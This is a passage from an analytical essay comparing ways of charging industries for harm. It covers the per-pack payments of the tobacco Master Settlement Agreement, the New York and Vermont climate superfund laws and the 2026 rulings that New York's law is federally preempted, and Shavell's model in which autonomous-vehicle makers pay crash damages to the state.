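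The 46 states were to receive $206 billion over the first 25 years. With the four separate settlements and some smaller payments, the total came to about $250 billion. The base payment rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $8 billion in 2004 and $9 billion from 2018, and the payments have no end date. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that payments rise by at least 3% a year for inflation but fall when the companies' sales drop below their 1997 level. The original companies divide the payments according to their current sales.

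In return, the states gave up their claims for past and future medical costs. The companies denied any wrongdoing in the *Master Settlement Agreement*. They agreed not to target children in their marketing, use cartoons, advertise on billboards or buses, put brand names on clothing, or pay for cigarettes to appear in films. They also had to publish millions of internal documents and close three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

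Individual smokers received nothing from the agreement but kept their right to sue. The published documents helped them begin to win lawsuits, although courts later reduced or overturned the largest awards. In 2001, a jury awarded one smoker $3 billion in punitive damages, which an appeal court reduced to $50 million.

### A charge on the next pack

*The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) reports that Americans smoked 480 billion cigarettes, or 24 billion packs, in 1997. Dividing the $8 billion base payment by that number of packs gives $0.33 a pack. Viscusi and Hersch use the same figure and put the charge at $0.40 with the four separate settlements included. If sales halved to 12 billion packs, the payment would fall to roughly $4 billion, which is still $0.33 a pack before inflation.

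The agreement works like a tax on cigarettes sold today. Suppose company A sold 10 billion packs a year when the industry was deceiving the public and now sells 2 billion, and company B sold 2 billion then and sells 10 billion now. At $0.33 a pack, A pays $660 million a year and B pays $3.3 billion. A charge for past wrongdoing would have put most of the bill on A, which sold far more cigarettes during the deception.

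Each state's share of the money was also only loosely related to the harm it had suffered. New York had 15.2% of the medical costs and California 8.6%, yet each received 13.0% of the money. Alabama, which had refused to sue, received a slightly larger share of the money than its share of the costs.

The American charge per pack stays roughly constant apart from inflation, so the total falls with sales. Despite more than two decades of inflation increases, the states expect about $7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. In Japan, by contrast, the levy's total depends on what patients need, so the rate rises as emissions fall.

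Smokers paid most of the charge. Cigarette sales fall only about 4% when prices rise 10%, so companies can pass on to customers most of a cost they all share. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the 1997 proposal would have raised $13 billion a year for governments while costing the companies about $1 billion in profits. People the companies had allegedly deceived therefore paid for the settlement, as in Rosenberg's example of customers who fund their own damages.

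There were good reasons to accept a charge per pack instead of a lump sum. A lump sum of $250 billion would have been about 30 times the industry's 1997 operating profit, and the companies could not have paid it. A charge per pack also raises the price of cigarettes, which discourages smoking, whereas a lump sum for past conduct does not change the cost of producing the next pack.

### Prices and smoking after 1998

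The average pack cost about $2.18 before the settlement, so adding $0.40 raised the price by 18%. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that this would cut sales by 7% to 13%, based on estimates of how smokers respond to prices. They also cite Sloan and Trogdon's study, which included the effect of the marketing rules and found that the agreement reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults. An article by Snyder (2007) on Bulow's later criticisms of the settlement gives a direct effect of about 4%.

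Those reductions are relative to the existing rate, so cutting a smoking rate of 23% by 5% lowers it by about one percentage point. Adult smoking fell much further, from 23.2% in 2000 to 11.5% in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*.

Much else changed in those years. Between 1998 and 2008, all but five states raised their cigarette taxes, 20 of them by at least $1 a pack. *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* followed a large sample of shops and found that the share of them in places that banned smoking in bars or restaurants grew from 1% to 46% between 2001 and 2011. Cigarette sales had already been falling since 1981.

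The settlement's effect on smoking is hard to isolate because prices rose in every state at about the same time, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Taxes differ between states and years, so they give researchers better evidence of how price affects smoking. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack* finds that a $1 higher price was associated with a 0.52 percentage point lower smoking rate between 2000 and 2019. On that basis, a $0.40 charge would lower the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, though this probably understates the effect in 1998, when $0.40 was a larger share of the price.

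The settlement may also have helped indirectly. Viscusi and Hersch think it encouraged states to raise their own tobacco taxes, but nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

The marketing rules changed how companies spent their money. In 2005 dollars, spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, while total marketing spending rose from $8 billion to $13 billion. By 2005, discounts and similar offers made up 93% of the total and would have offset some of the price increase.

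### Where the money went

The agreement's preamble included the phrase "significant funding for the advancement of public health", but no clause required state legislatures to provide that funding. Between 2000 and 2005, states allocated 30% of their settlement money to health programmes of all kinds and 23% to budget shortfalls. Tobacco control received 3.5%, or $1.94 billion, slightly less than the $2.01 billion allocated to tobacco growers and economic development in tobacco regions.

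States still spend little of their tobacco revenue on prevention. In fiscal 2026 they will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 3.4% of what they collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes together, and 22% of the $3.3 billion that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets the recommended level. The settlement payments alone could fund the recommended programmes in every state twice over.

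Kentucky puts half of its settlement money into agricultural diversification and reserves none for prevention, as lexingtonky.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports.

States can defend putting the settlement money into their general budgets. They had sued to recover money that taxpayers had already spent, and recovered money would normally go back to the general budget. This is a fair answer to the charge that they misused damages, but a weaker answer to the charge that they broke a promise, because they had said that the agreement would fund public health.

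Some states also sold the right to part of their future payments to special authorities, which issue bonds and repay investors from the companies' payments. Washington's Tobacco Settlement Authority, for example, bought 29.2% of the state's payments from July 2003 onwards. By 2005, 15 states had raised $16 billion this way, including $4.2 billion in New York, and had spent most of it on deficits, construction and other purposes unrelated to smoking. Bulow argues that calling the money a settlement, when it was effectively a tax, let states borrow against it without breaking their balanced-budget rules.

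### Whether states came to need cigarette sales

Critics say the settlement gave states a reason to want people to keep smoking. In January 1999 a legislator asked Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, whether the money would disappear if virtually everyone quit. She told the North Dakota House Finance and Taxation Committee (1999) that it would.

The settlement gave the states a financial interest in the survival of Philip Morris, even as their own residents were suing it. This was clearest in 2003, when an Illinois court ordered the company to pay $10.2 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, Philip Morris had to post a $12 billion bond, which threatened its April payment to the states. Bonds backed by settlement money lost 20% of their value. California cancelled a bond sale, and New York went ahead with its own only after promising to cover any shortfall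 from its general revenue. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

The states' financial interest in cigarette sales is weaker than it appears, because each state receives a fixed percentage of a national total. If a state with a 2% share persuades its residents to buy 40 million fewer packs, national payments fall by $16 million at $0.40 a pack, but the state loses only $320,000. With an ordinary cigarette tax of $1 a pack, it would lose $40 million. In 2003, settlement payments also made up less than 1% of revenue in every state except Mississippi. States kept raising cigarette taxes, which reduces smoking.

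Higher tobacco taxes bring in money, however, so they are a poor test of whether states will give up revenue to reduce smoking. Prevention programmes are a better test because they cost money and also reduce tobacco revenue, and states have underfunded them for decades. The settlement may be only a small part of the reason for this underfunding, since states now collect twice as much from tobacco taxes as from settlement payments.

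### Whether the deal protected the big companies

If only the companies that signed had to pay, other companies could have undercut them by about $0.40 a pack. The agreement therefore reduces the payments when the signatories lose market share and independent economists find that the settlement was a significant cause. If their share fell from 99% in 1997 to 92%, the first two points would not count, and payments would fall by 3% for each of the other five, or 15% in total.

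A state can avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that imposes similar costs on manufacturers outside the agreement. Its share of the cut then falls on states that haven't done so. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids explains that, under the model law, these manufacturers must either join the agreement or pay an equal amount into an escrow account. Each manufacturer's account can pay only judgments or settlements against that manufacturer, which gets back whatever remains after 25 years.

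If the settlement payments are for past deception, it is unfair to make a new cigarette company pay, because it could not have taken part. If they are a charge for the harm cigarettes will do, a new company should pay, because its cigarettes also make people ill. Exempting it would also let smokers avoid the price increase by switching brands. Treating the payments as a charge for future harm fits how they work, but it undermines the states' description of them as damages for past conduct.

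Bulow claims that the deal also let the big companies raise prices by about $2 per carton of ten packs beyond their added costs. *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases* reports that a pack in Minnesota cost $0.76 more in 1999, nearly twice the combined settlement charge, which is consistent with Bulow's claim.

Market shares give less support to the criticism. Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both 1998 and 2005, and a standard index of market concentration barely changed. The combined share of companies outside the six largest grew from about 1% to 8%. Viscusi and Hersch therefore find no firm evidence of serious harm to competition. But the escrow laws may still have had an effect, because without them new companies might have grown faster and kept prices down.

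### Earmarks and charges per pack

States spent so little on prevention partly because the agreement contained no binding earmark. Later opioid settlements restricted how governments could use most of the money. Even a binding earmark can fail, because a legislature can spend the new money on prevention and cut its existing prevention budget. Enforcing an earmark therefore requires checking the state's total prevention spending as well as how it used the payments.

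A charge on sales is easy to calculate and collect, and it reduces smoking. But it gives companies no reason to make cigarettes less dangerous, because a company that halved the risk of each cigarette would owe the same per pack. Bulow and Klemperer suggest that public health advocates should prefer a tax on tar and nicotine, which would reward companies for reducing them.

Penalties can also be based on measured harm, but they are then only as reliable as the measurement. Under the failed Senate bill, companies would eventually have paid $1,000 a year for every young smoker above 40% of the starting number. The count would have come from a survey of about 50,000 respondents representing 19 million young people, or about 380 for each respondent. One more teenager naming a company's brand would therefore have cost that company about $380,000. Bulow and Klemperer point out that falsely claiming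 to smoke a leading brand would have been one of the most damaging things a teenager who opposed smoking could do to the industry.

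## Climate superfund laws in Vermont and New York

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed laws that charge fossil fuel companies for their past production, whereas cigarette companies pay according to their current sales. The money is meant for flood defences and other protection against climate change. Federal judges have since struck down New York's law. Both states modelled their laws on the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, a federal law usually called CERCLA or Superfund.

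### The federal model

Under CERCLA, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site contaminated with hazardous waste and recover the cost from the site's owner, from whoever ran it when the waste arrived, or from the companies that sent the waste there. Liability is strict and retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped lawfully before 1980.

Liability under CERCLA is often also joint, so EPA can collect the whole cost from any one responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose five companies sent equal amounts of waste to a site that costs $50 million to clean, and three of them have gone bankrupt. EPA can recover all $50 million from the other two, rather than the $20 million it would recover if each company owed only its own share. Congress created a fund, financed by taxes on crude oil and chemicals, for sites where no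 solvent company remains. It let those taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and revived them in 2021 and 2022.

CERCLA can still impose new costs for past conduct. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld EPA's decision to list two industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel.

EPA must connect each company to a particular site, but it does not have to show whose barrel leaked. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so a climate law needs some other way to decide who pays.

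### How the state laws divide the bill

*The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* (McKean, 2026) explains that the Vermont and New York laws both apply to companies that extracted fossil fuels or refined crude oil and were responsible for more than one billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over a set period. Vermont counts emissions from 1995 to 2024, and New York from 2000 to 2024. Companies are strictly liable, as under CERCLA, but each owes only its own share.

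The laws count emissions worldwide, including those released when customers burn a company's fuel in cars and power stations. *Reply Memorandum in Support of New York's Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (James, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), New York's brief defending its law, calls these customer emissions the "lion's share" of the emissions the law covers.

New York fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years, and a company's payment is:

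payment = $75 billion × company's covered emissions ÷ covered emissions of all responsible companies

A company with 5% of the covered emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year for 25 years. Because the total is fixed, each company's bill also depends on who else has to pay. In 2025 New York amended its law to exclude companies without sufficient connection to the state. If the amendment removed companies with a fifth of the covered emissions, the first company's share would rise to 6.25% and its bill to about $4.7 billion.

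Vermont's law requires the state treasurer to estimate what the emissions cost the state and its residents, rather than setting a total itself. The state then charges each company for its share.

New York's law would pay for projects such as flood protection and better drainage, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026). Vermont's money would also go to adaptation, which means preparing for climate change and limiting its damage. Neither law pays damages to a family whose house has flooded. McKean reports that neither state planned to put its law into effect until 2028.

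### Estimating the harm

A state can divide a charge among companies according to their emissions without knowing how much harm the emissions did. But it needs an estimate of the harm to decide how large the total charge should be, or to show a court that a company contributed to damage in the state. Researchers in attribution science produce these estimates.

Researchers first convert a company's production records into emissions. They then run a climate model twice, once with all the world's emissions and once without the company's, and treat the difference as the company's contribution to warming. Next they estimate how that warming changed heatwaves, rainfall or sea level in the state. Finally they convert those changes into money, using data on how past heat and flooding affected crops, buildings and incomes. To estimate a state's total losses from climate change, they leave all human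 emissions out of the second run.

Each stage adds uncertainty, and the last requires non-scientific choices, such as whether to count damage to houses built on a known flood plain.

Harm that begins at a threshold is especially hard to divide. Suppose warming raised a flood by 10 centimetres, and the water rose 2 centimetres above a sea wall and did $100 million of damage. A company that caused 30% of the warming raised the water by 3 centimetres. Without that company's emissions, the water would have stayed below the top of the wall, so a method that removes one company at a time attributes the whole $100 million to it. If two other companies also caused 30% each, the method attributes $100 million to each of them too. If 20 companies each caused 5%, removing any one of them would lower the water by only half a centimetre, which would not have prevented the flood, so the method attributes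 no damage to any of them. Dividing the damage in proportion to emissions avoids both results, because a company with 30% pays $30 million and a company with 5% pays $5 million.

The two sides in the New York litigation disagreed about whether anyone can trace climate harm to a particular company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that challenged the law, argued that nobody can trace greenhouse gases to their source once they have mixed in the atmosphere. The state relied on Justin Mankin, a climate scientist, who testified that researchers can attribute local harm to one company's emissions. The Chamber replied that he hadn't done so for any company in this case. The state said this was because the Chamber had sued before the state had written its regulations. The state also cited a 2006 case about MTBE, a petrol additive, as a precedent for dividing liability without tracing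 every molecule.

New York's legislature set its $75 billion by political judgement rather than attribution science. It described the sum as a small percentage of what climate change will cost the state, large enough to help taxpayers and small enough not to punish the industry. This spares the state a scientific dispute over the amount, but the state can't say a company's payment equals the harm it did. Vermont could make that claim, but only if its treasurer's estimate survives challenge.

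The producers did not burn most of the fuel themselves, so they can also argue that their customers caused the harm. James and colleagues answer with *Young v. Masci* (1933), in which the Supreme Court allowed New York law to make a New Jersey man liable after someone he had lent his car to injured a person in New York. The case shows that a third party's part in the harm need not excuse the producer, but not that the producer should pay the full share and the driver or power station nothing.

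### What a charge on past emissions can deter

New York's law bills companies for their emissions from 2000 to 2024, which they can no longer reduce. A company's bill therefore stays the same whether it pumps more oil in 2027 or closes every well. The economist Don Fullerton testified for New York that the charge is a fixed cost and would not change what companies do in the future. The part of Japan's levy that depends on emissions from 1982 to 1986 has the same weakness.

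Industry representatives said that payment demands would affect their investment and production decisions. James and colleagues point out that none said the law would force a company to produce less or raise prices. Fullerton's argument is sound for a company that can borrow easily, but a company short of cash might have to cut investment to pay.

A retroactive charge can still deter future emissions if companies expect another one. Suppose the companies covered by New York's law produced 300 billion tonnes of emissions between them. The law's $75 billion charge would then be $0.25 a tonne. A company that sees a 20% chance of a similar charge on its future emissions faces an expected cost of $0.05 a tonne, or about two cents on a barrel of oil. That is too little to deter emissions, although similar charges by dozens of states might add up to enough.

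New York had a legal reason to deny that its charge would discourage emissions. Such a charge looks like a regulation of emissions, and the challengers said only the federal government could regulate them. When the Chamber suggested that New York might amend or re-enact its law, the state dismissed this as speculation.

### Two rulings against New York

Twenty-two states, a coal producer and several business groups challenged New York's act in court, and on 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes held that federal law preempts (overrides) it. The federal government brought another case, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion on 23 September and permanently barred the state from enforcing the act.

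Both judges relied on *City of New York v. Chevron Corp.* (2021), in which the federal appeals court for the region rejected New York City's climate change claims against five oil companies. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act* (2026) explains how Sannes applied that decision. Federal judges had developed their own rules for pollution that crosses state lines, but Congress displaced them with the Clean Air Act, the statute under which EPA limits air pollution. States can therefore act in this area only where the Act allows. The Act lets a state set standards for pollution sources within its borders and lets people sue under the law of the state where the pollution began. Sannes found nothing in it that allows a state to charge for emissions worldwide.

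New York mainly answered that its law charges companies for past emissions and does not regulate future ones. James and colleagues added that the city had sought a court order against the companies as well as money, and that the earlier case had not involved evidence about how a charge affects conduct. Sannes saw "very little daylight" between the city's claims and the state's law, since both make companies pay for worldwide emissions, and said that a duty to pay compensation can govern conduct. According to Mondaq (2026), Castel held that the charge in practice regulates those emissions.

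Fullerton's evidence makes that last point doubtful, because companies have little reason to change their conduct in response to a bill they can't reduce. But winning this argument would not have been enough for New York. According to Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026), Sannes also held that whether the payment was for past conduct didn't matter, because Congress had put domestic greenhouse gas emissions under exclusive federal control.

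New York had a precedent for separating compensation from regulation. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act, which regulates water pollution, did not rule out damages for an oil spill. West Virginia, which led the states suing New York, replied that the decision concerned federal maritime law. The decision therefore gives only indirect support to a state that wants to impose charges under its own law.

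New York also pointed to a change at EPA. In February 2026 the agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger public health, and said the relevant section of the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate them. James and colleagues argued that the act can't both regulate greenhouse gases comprehensively and leave EPA without authority over vehicle emissions, the largest American source. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), Sannes answered that preemption depends on the system Congress created, regardless of how EPA uses its authority.

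That answer is less convincing because EPA had denied that Congress gave it the power, at least over vehicles, rather than deciding not to use a power it had. New York could make only limited use of this point because it believes EPA is wrong and is challenging the withdrawal in another court.

The Clean Air Act does not cover emissions abroad, so the judges needed a separate legal ground to block charges on foreign producers. Both held that such charges would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. Castel called climate change a "uniquely international problem" that the United States cannot solve alone.

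### The constitutional claims left undecided

Having found the law preempted, Sannes did not need to decide the challengers' other claims.

| Claim | What it alleges |
|---|---|
| Commerce Clause | The law discriminates against or burdens trade between states |
| Foreign Commerce Clause | The law interferes with foreign trade |
| Due process, federal and state | The law unfairly penalises companies for past conduct, much of it outside New York |
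| Equal protection | The law treats similar companies differently without good reason |
| Excessive fines | The charge is a punishment out of proportion to any wrong |
| Takings, federal and state | The law takes private property without compensation |

She also did not decide whether the Constitution's division of power among the states would bar the law even without the Clean Air Act. The challengers argue that each state is an equal sovereign, so New York can't penalise a company for lawful work in West Virginia. Castel dismissed the federal government's remaining claims without prejudice, so the government can bring them again.

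New York has a good answer to the Commerce Clause claim. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court said that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. The challengers would have to show that New York favours its own companies over outsiders, but the law applies to all large producers, wherever they are based.

The due process claim is harder to assess. *Young v. Masci* supports New York because it allows a state to hold people responsible for acts elsewhere that cause injuries within its borders. The challengers cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which the Supreme Court overturned punitive damages meant to make a carmaker change its policy nationwide. James and colleagues reply that New York is seeking compensation, not punishment. But the state has not calculated how much of its loss each company caused, which makes the charge harder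 to defend as compensation.

A ruling in Oregon is more encouraging for states. In August 2026 a federal court upheld the state's recycling law, which makes producers help pay for handling the packaging they sell in Oregon, and rejected challenges under the Commerce Clause and the Due Process Clause, Gravel2Gavel reports. However, Oregon's law is easier to defend than the climate superfund laws because it charges for products sold in the state.

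### The appeals, Vermont and the Supreme Court

New York appealed both rulings on 23 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). The appeals go to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *City of New York*. A panel of its judges must normally follow that decision unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the rule.

The Supreme Court could do so in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018, alleging that the companies had misled the public about the dangers of fossil fuels and left local taxpayers with the costs of fires, floods and drought. In May 2025 Colorado's highest court allowed the case to proceed, and the companies appealed.

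The US Supreme Court heard the appeal on 5 October 2026. Much of the argument concerned whether a state harmed by pollution can apply its own law to pollution from elsewhere, as National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyer warned that 90,000 local governments could make national energy policy by asking juries for huge damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that four of the Court's decisions since 1972 treat pollution that crosses state lines as a matter for federal law, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

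Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, responded differently from New York to the claim that his client was regulating emissions. He said that the Clean Air Act lets EPA cap emissions from particular sources but does not stop states from passing laws that indirectly raise the cost of fossil fuels and reduce their use, as Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports. This defence would also protect a charge designed to deter, whereas New York's defence depends on showing that its charge has no deterrent effect.

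The Court may not settle the question. Several justices doubted whether they could hear the case before a trial. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so the other eight could also split four to four, which would let Boulder's case continue without setting a precedent for other courts. On 20 November, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) still described the decision as forthcoming. Aspen Public Radio did not expect one before spring 2027.

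A ruling for Boulder on the main question would weaken the basis for both New York decisions. New York could still lose because it charges the companies for lawful production without finding anyone at fault, whereas Boulder accuses them of deception.

Business groups and the federal government have challenged Vermont's act in separate cases. The district court heard arguments in both in March 2026, and Mother Jones reported in September that a decision was due that autumn. Vermont is also in the Second Circuit, so *City of New York* binds the judge there. The judge could still rule for Vermont by limiting that decision to claims based on court-made law, not statutes like Vermont's. Sannes rejected this distinction because New York did not explain why it should matter.

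Lawmakers in 11 other states had introduced similar bills by September 2026. All had failed except New Jersey's, which had stalled. Legislators in Minnesota, Washington and Connecticut told Mother Jones that they still intended to pursue such laws. Minnesota and Washington lie outside the Second Circuit, so its decisions do not bind federal courts there.

### Which objections could defeat other state funds

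The Clean Air Act argument depends on the history of air pollution law: federal judges made the first rules, and Congress later replaced them. A state fund for a different harm, such as AI-assisted fraud, would not face the same argument unless Congress had passed a comparable statute. Courts usually presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law on matters that states have traditionally handled, including compensation for injuries within their borders. Sannes refused to apply that presumption because she considered interstate air pollution a federal matter from the start.

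Both judges stressed that climate change is an international problem, so their reasoning on foreign affairs would be easier to distinguish in a case about a local harm. But a state that charged foreign companies for their activity abroad could face the foreign affairs objection whatever the harm.

The undecided constitutional claims are independent of pollution law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in its last brief that the Constitution's structure bars New York's act whatever EPA does. If a court agreed that no state may charge for conduct outside its borders, it could strike down any state fund that sets each payer's share by its worldwide activity. Gravel2Gavel warns that spending the money within the state may not save such a fund, because the objection concerns the conduct that triggers the payment.

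A state could reduce this risk by charging for sales within its borders, as Oregon does. If a company had 5% of covered emissions worldwide but sold 12% of the fuel in New York, dividing the $75 billion according to local sales would raise its bill from $3.75 billion to $9 billion. This method would be easier to defend in court but would match the harm less closely, because most of the emissions that warm New York come from fuel burned elsewhere.

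## Autonomous vehicles: damages paid to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020) proposes that when self-driving cars collide, their manufacturers should pay damages to the state and nothing to the people hurt. New York wants fossil fuel companies to pay the state because nobody can match one company's emissions to one flooded house, but it is usually obvious which vehicles were involved in a crash. Shavell's reason is instead deterrence. He argues that because each owner is both an injurer and a victim, compensating both of them cancels the incentive that liability should create.

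### Who travels, who buys and who chooses the safety

Every vehicle in Shavell's model drives itself, so there is no driver who could be at fault. People buy their vehicles from competing manufacturers. The manufacturers build in the sensors, software and crash protection, but buyers know how safe each vehicle is and choose how much safety to pay for. Buyers also choose how far to travel. Shavell leaves out vehicles for hire.

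In Shavell's model, every crash involves two vehicles, and both suffer the same harm. The number of times two vehicles come close enough to collide rises in proportion to the mileage of each. The probability that such an encounter ends in a crash depends on how safe both vehicles are. Each manufacturer owes damages even if its vehicle has no defect, because Shavell treats each vehicle's presence as a cause of the crash.

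In Shavell's example, A's car costs $30,000 and B's costs $35,000. Each year A travels 10,000 miles, B travels 15,000, and they have 50 encounters. Each encounter has a 0.3% chance of ending in a crash, which gives 0.15 crashes a year. Shavell says this is far more than one would really expect. Each crash does $25,000 of harm to each of them, or $50,000 in total.

A could buy a safer car for $31,000, which would cut the chance of a crash to 0.25% per encounter. This would mean 0.025 fewer crashes a year and prevent $1,250 of harm for an extra $1,000, so A should buy it. If A instead travelled another 1,000 miles in the $30,000 car, that would add 0.015 crashes, or $750 of expected harm, so A should make the extra journeys only if they are worth more than $750.

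### One collision under three rules

With no liability, A bears only A's own $25,000 loss in each crash. The safer car saves A 0.025 × $25,000, or $625, so A doesn't pay $1,000 for it. The extra 1,000 miles cost A $375, so A makes journeys worth $500 even though they do $750 of harm.

If each manufacturer must compensate the owner of the other car, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and B's manufacturer pays A $25,000, so neither owner bears a loss from the crash. But Shavell argues that A's manufacturer will recover its expected payments through a fee of $375 for every 1,000 miles. If it raised the price of the car instead, A would have no reason to travel less after buying it, and the price would have to cover the additional crashes. With the mileage fee, A pays $3,750 a year in the $30,000 car and $3,125 in the safer one. The safer car again saves A $625 a year, so A still buys the less safe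 one.

Shavell argues that a manufacturer would build the same car whether or not it had to pay damages. Buyers who bear their own losses already demand some safety. Compensating them removes that demand, but the mileage fee creates an equal one.

If the manufacturers pay the state instead, A pays the same mileage fee but receives no compensation, so A also bears A's own loss. The safer car therefore saves A $625 in fees and $625 in expected losses. A buys it, and travels the extra 1,000 miles only if they are worth more than $750.

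| | No liability | Manufacturer compensates the other owner | Manufacturer pays the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own loss in a crash | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Compensation A receives | $0 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Liability passed on to A in fees, per crash | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost to A per crash | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| A's saving from the safer car | $625 | $625 | $1,250 |
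| Cost to A of 1,000 extra miles | $375 | $375 | $750 |

The same result in symbols is that A chooses safety spending x and mileage y to maximise

b(y) − x − kyYq(x)L

where b(y) is what the travel is worth to A, Y is B's mileage, k converts the two mileages into encounters, q(x) is the probability of a crash per encounter, and L is what each crash costs A. If h is the harm to each car, L equals h both with no liability and with compensation. When the money goes to the state, L equals 2h, which is the full harm to society.

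Shavell shows that paying damages to the state makes the ideal outcome an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else keeps to it. If damages go to victims instead, or if nobody is liable, people travel too much and buy too little safety, given what others do. Cars could still end up safer than in the ideal outcome, because heavier traffic gives everyone more reason to buy protection.

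If A's manufacturer owed damages to B only for selling a car less safe than it should be, A would buy the $31,000 car to avoid the mileage fee. But A would still travel too much, as people generally do under negligence. *Liability for Robots* instead proposes that manufacturers be liable for the accidents that still happen when nobody is negligent.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Strict liability with compensation has no effect in Shavell's model partly because buyers know how safe each car is. He thinks this assumption is reasonable if manufacturers sell many cars of each type and independent bodies test them. If buyers couldn't judge how safe a car is, a manufacturer facing no liability would have little reason to spend money on safety. Making the manufacturer compensate crash victims would then make cars safer.

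The equivalence also depends on what a safety feature does. Suppose an external airbag halves the harm to the other car in each crash. With 0.15 crashes a year, it prevents $1,875 of harm to B, but with no liability A saves nothing by buying it. If A's manufacturer has to compensate B, the airbag cuts A's fees by the full $1,875. However, compensation removes A's incentive to buy features that protect only A, because B's manufacturer pays for A's losses. Shavell is right that each owner bears about half of the total harm under either rule, but for A, that half is A's own losses with no liability and B's losses with compensation. Payment to the state makes A take account of both.

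Paying damages to the state could lead to too much spending on safety when one company makes both cars. Under this rule, A and B each bear $50,000 for a crash that did $50,000 of harm in total, much like the double charge in Cooter and Porat's scheme for polluters. Shavell says this is right only because A and B are strangers who decide separately, and that two people deciding together would spend too much on safety. A manufacturer whose software runs in both cars is in a similar position when it decides how thoroughly to test an update. Compensating victims would already make it pay $50,000 per crash. If it paid the state instead, the owners would bear another $50,000 of losses, which they would also pay the manufacturer to prevent.

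### What injured people would rely on

Under Shavell's scheme, an injured passenger would claim on first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. He points out that this insurance is already widespread and costs less to run than the courts, so he does not consider it a disadvantage that the passenger gets no compensation from the other side.

A's insurance premium must rise with mileage and fall when A buys a safer car. If A's insurer covered the $25,000 loss for a flat premium, A would bear only the $25,000 passed on through the mileage fee, and would again have half the incentive A should have. Self-driving cars would record the information insurers need to set premiums this way.

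People without insurance would get nothing, so a government that adopted the scheme would probably have to make cover compulsory or provide it. It could use the manufacturers' payments to subsidize cover, as long as it gave everyone the same amount, because a subsidy that rose with each person's crashes would again weaken the incentive to avoid them. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a rival proposal, in which manufacturers would finance a fund that compensates injured people directly.

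### Who would report the crash

Victims who expect compensation have a reason to report a crash and prove their losses. Paying damages to the state instead removes that reason and gives the parties a reason to hide the crash, because doing so would save them a combined $50,000.

Shavell says that self-driving cars will be linked to electronic systems that continuously record their movements. The law would require those systems to report crashes. He expects the rest to be straightforward because there would be no fault to prove and no defences to hear. The state could assess damages by a routine procedure, and specialised courts could handle disputes.

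This answer works well for establishing that a crash happened but less well for measuring the harm. A record of the impact does not show whether a passenger's back injury cost $5,000 or $500,000. The manufacturer would have a strong reason to argue for the lower figure, and the passenger would have no reason to help the state prove the higher one. The manufacturer might also run the system that is supposed to report the harm. The state could check the manufacturer's figures by requiring insurers to report their customers' claims, though ordinary policies would leave out much of the pain and suffering.

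Shavell takes concealment seriously enough that he hesitates to recommend the scheme for other kinds of accident, where no machine keeps a record.

### Separating what one side pays from what the other receives

A state can give victims part of the damages and keep the rest. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, treat the defendant's payment and the claimant's award as separate amounts. The government keeps the difference if the payment is larger and pays it if the award is larger. Some American states were already taking a share of punitive damages at the time. In Iowa, for example, the claimant in certain cases kept 25% and the rest went to a public fund.

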